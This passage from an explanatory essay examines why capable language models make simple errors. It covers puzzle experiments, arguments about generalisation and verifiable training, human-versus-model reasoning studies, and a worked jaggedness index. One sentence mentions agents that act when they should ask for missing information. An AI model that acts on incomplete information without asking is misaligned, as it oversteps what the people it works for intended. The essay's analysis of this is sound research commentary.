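If patchy skill explains the errors of large models, they should make mistakes where examples are rare or where a question resembles a common one with a different answer. The car wash question and the altered puzzles about Alice's family fit this well. Miscounted objects fit less obviously, since pictures of a few mugs or keys are unlikely to be rare, though captions that give the exact number may be. Bhatia's experiment shows that such gaps in skill can arise, but it doesn't show that they cause any particular error in GPT or Claude. Bhatia's model was trained on only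 one kind of starting board, while commercial models train on an enormous variety of text and pictures.

More training examples don't always fill a gap in a model's abilities. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research on why standard training fails to teach models to multiply large numbers. The model has to learn the process of keeping partial products for later, not just a pattern in the answers.

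### Naming the method without using it

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, gave five models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution, pieces vanished and reappeared, although its reasoning trace included several claims of double-checking. The other four models each made at least one diagonal move, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver found a solution with 15.

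In another attempt, Sotala first asked Claude how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle in general, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala gave it the same pieces in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

Sotala concludes that models do well on tasks close to their training but can't generalise to tasks that an elementary schoolchild could manage. The post quotes a related idea from Thane Ruthenis, that people build a new model of the problem in front of them, while an LLM finds the most similar problem it knows and fills in the details. GPT-5.5 may have done this when it mistook an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout.

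Sotala's evidence is a handful of conversations with models from early 2025. The general question may have reminded Claude that it could write a program, in which case it had the ability and didn't use it. Sotala also says that future models' success on these puzzles would mean nothing, because companies could easily train on them. That is reasonable for published puzzles, but it means the claim has to be tested on unpublished tasks. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games come close to that, and GPT-6 Astra's results on them count against the strongest version of Sotala's claim, even if the model had practised on similar games.

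### Mitchell and Marcus on generalisation

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues more broadly in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but much less so in LLMs. She attributes the difference to how each learns. People explore the world, intervene in it and care about what happens, while an LLM passively predicts the next token, so any internal model of the world it forms is unlike ours. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says that LLMs "generalize dramatically worse than people".

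Models learn by passive prediction only in the first stage of training, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by trying solutions and seeing which worked, and newer models have had far more practice of this kind. They still make simple errors, so either passive prediction is not the main cause or the practice covers too few situations.

Gary Marcus attributes the errors to LLMs' lack of symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables, as ordinary programs do. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises his view that LLMs will remain fundamentally limited unless developers combine them with such methods. He also says AI companies have quietly begun to do this, for instance in Claude Code.

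On this view, a model should generalise better once it works with explicit rules. GPT-6 Astra used such rules in ARC-AGI-3, writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He still expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's notes suggest that explicit rules help. They are weaker evidence that a neural network needs a separate symbolic component, because the model wrote the rules itself, as text. Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works, and without that information nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its performance comes from the network alone.

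### Better at what a program can check

Models may be better at mathematics and code than at open-ended work because reinforcement learning works best with answers that a program can check. A business strategy has no such check, so developers must rely on slower and less certain judgements.

Measurements from November support this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

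The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also fits this pattern, according to Marcus (2026) in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* The work relied on Alpöge's guidance, on Lean, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the results OpenAI released in October could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean, and that nobody could tell which without details such as the failure rate. The unit distance disproof is a partial counterexample. The model wrote it as an ordinary mathematical argument that people could read and check, although an automatic grader had selected it first.

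Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, and models apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to less checkable ones. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's findings on judgement don't contradict him, because they show how good models are now, not how fast they are improving.

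Verifiability leaves a serious gap as an explanation of simple errors. A program can check the number of keys in a picture, or whether a model answered "drive", as easily as it can check a contest answer, yet models still miscount keys. Developers also have to include enough questions of the right kind in training, so patchy examples are again part of the explanation.

The explanation better fits agents that act when they should ask, since training on finished results may never reward them for saying they lack information.

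### When the test is at fault

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it) to comparisons of people and machines. He argued that these comparisons are fair only if both work under similar constraints.

If unfair conditions cause an error, it should become rarer when the conditions are made fair. This happened in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled once its software stopped discarding its reasoning between moves. In a way, it also happened when Apple removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. But fairer conditions often reduce errors without eliminating them. Humanity's First Exam has no harness that could explain the errors, and models still get some of its questions wrong in every attempt.

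This argument goes too far if critics can always blame the test conditions, because then no failure could ever count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. The best evidence for a hidden ability is a change in those conditions that reveals it without supplying any of the answer. OpenAI's settings meet this standard because they contain nothing about the games. A harness that replays human moves clearly fails it.

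Unfair tests can make models look better as well as worse. Mitchell's essay describes how GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen many of the earlier questions. In a 2018 case, a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.

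Researchers who study babies and animals have long had to rule out such shortcuts. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes adapting their methods to AI. One of her examples is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small, unintended movements by its questioners. Psychologists discovered this by having someone who didn't know the answers ask the questions. The question pairs by Li and colleagues, which replace a couch with a lamp, are the same kind of control and can be used to detect a model that recommends driving whatever the task.

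### People get confused by stew

Calling an error one that "no person would make" assumes that people reason consistently, at least about everyday matters. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this assumption with 142 people and 46 models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. Each question described a simple scene and offered two ways to complete it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but people answered questions of this kind correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 64% of the time when the object was distant, such as a city.

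People averaged 71% across all the questions, while the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. Gemma-4-12b, a much smaller model, scored only 61% but made errors most like people's. Its results correlated with theirs at 0.89 across the 22 kinds of question.

Inattention doesn't explain the human errors. Participants defended their mistakes, and when Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group of 70 people some questions twice, a wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time by a factor of about 3.8.

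Changing a single irrelevant word could also reverse the result. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. Unlike the wrong answers to the painting question, this may be less a mistake than a different reading of the scene, since someone who turns on a stove near a stew probably means to heat it.

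The researchers then examined Gemma's attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to the content of a question, such as whether it mentioned a painting or a mountain. Others responded to its structure, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off random ones. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model resembles people because it matches patterns, and that people probably do much the same. The evidence about people is indirect, since researchers can't switch off parts of human reasoning in the same way.

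*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an older blog post, reached a similar view after its author asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions for GPT. It argues that people don't have neat models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well.

These results undermine the inference that a system can't be reasoning if irrelevant details lead it into mistakes, but they don't explain why models and people often make mistakes in different places. The strongest models in the study were less like people because they avoided common human mistakes, and in Humanity's First Exam the order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of the order for people.

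The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal in 1988, observing that AI could excel at some demanding tasks and still struggle with basic ones. Perception needed much more computation than high-level reasoning. People judge difficulty by their own experience, which can mislead them when they predict where a model will fail. They can easily see how many keys are on a ring, for example, but the same task may be hard for a machine.

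### A measure of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, keep the human yardstick but make it explicit. They compare a model's score on each task with the human average, measured in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

To stop one extreme result from dominating, they cap each z at a fixed limit, for example 3 in either direction. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these scores:

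J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of zero, however good or bad it is. The paper works through an example with two tasks, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
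| Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | 13.20 | 41% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, z | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, score | 14.25 | 75% | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, z | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, here (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. The newer model improved on both tasks but much more on the puzzles, so its J fell to 0.91.

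Morris and colleagues suggest that calculating the index at each stage of training might show whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models more jagged, as the argument about verifiable tasks predicts. They also propose comparing the measured profile with the one users experience, since a large difference could mean that the tests don't reflect real tasks.

The index depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers consider three kinds of list: mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as writing, and the jobs people actually use AI for. Each could give the same model a different index. The index also depends on the human scores. A model with perfect marks on both tests in the example would still count as slightly jagged, because its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57, giving an index of about 0.47.

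The index also uses one average score per task, which hides unevenness within a task. For example, a model may answer the car wash question correctly but get a close variant wrong.
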